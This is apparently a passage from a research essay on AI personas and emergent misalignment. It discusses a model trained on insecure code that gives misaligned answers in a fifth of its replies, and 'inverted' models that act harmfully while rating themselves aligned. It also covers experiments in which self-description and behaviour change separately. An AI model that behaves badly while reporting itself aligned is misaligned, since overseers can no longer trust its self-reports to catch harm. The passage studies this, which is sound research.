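Beckmann and Butlin would probably say that LawBot is the assistant playing the role of a judge, not something between two personas. They distinguish a persona from the shallower roles it can perform. They cite work by Berczi and Kim in which the assistant refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort did not.

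This affects the rarity test, because an assistant that only sounds like a judge shouldn't count as an intermediate character. One check would be to ask LawBot for a firm ruling in a custody dispute, which a judge would give but an assistant would usually avoid. If LawBot always responds as the assistant would, the blend is mostly superficial.

### A model that is misaligned in a fifth of its replies

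The original model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the selected questions 20% of the time, so its overall disposition is somewhere between that of the default assistant and that of a model that is always misaligned. Training could have brought it there through any number of small steps, and there is no reason to call one of them the boundary.

The character could still be entirely good or entirely bad within a single conversation. Checking this would require asking several questions in the same conversation.

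An average trait profile would be misleading here because it could describe a mildly careless adviser who appears in none of the answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result of such training as a broadly coherent "evil" persona and put the original rate of misaligned answers at 50%, not 20%. But the rate alone doesn't establish a coherent evil persona, since even at 50%, half of the answers are not misaligned.

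### A model that acts badly and calls itself aligned

Even the overall disposition of models with inverted personas cannot be placed at a single point between aligned and misaligned, because how these models behave does not match how they describe themselves.

However, the contrast with the coherent personas may be smaller than it looks. Weckauff and colleagues asked models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned description, which imposes a cut-off. The inverted models rated themselves in the aligned half of the scale but well above zero, and a model with such a rating may well choose the aligned description in every trial.

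The contrast disappears on another measure. Weckauff and colleagues asked the models to predict how harmful a judge would find their replies, and both kinds guessed too high for harmless replies and too low for harmful ones. This isn't strong evidence that the two kinds are alike, because any model that guesses poorly and stays near the middle of the scale would show the same pattern.

Behavior and self-description can also change separately. In another experiment, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad financial, medical or sports advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but the share of harmful replies was almost the same. If a persona is a trait profile, behavior and self-description can have different transition points, so researchers who want to say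 when a model became misaligned would need to report both.
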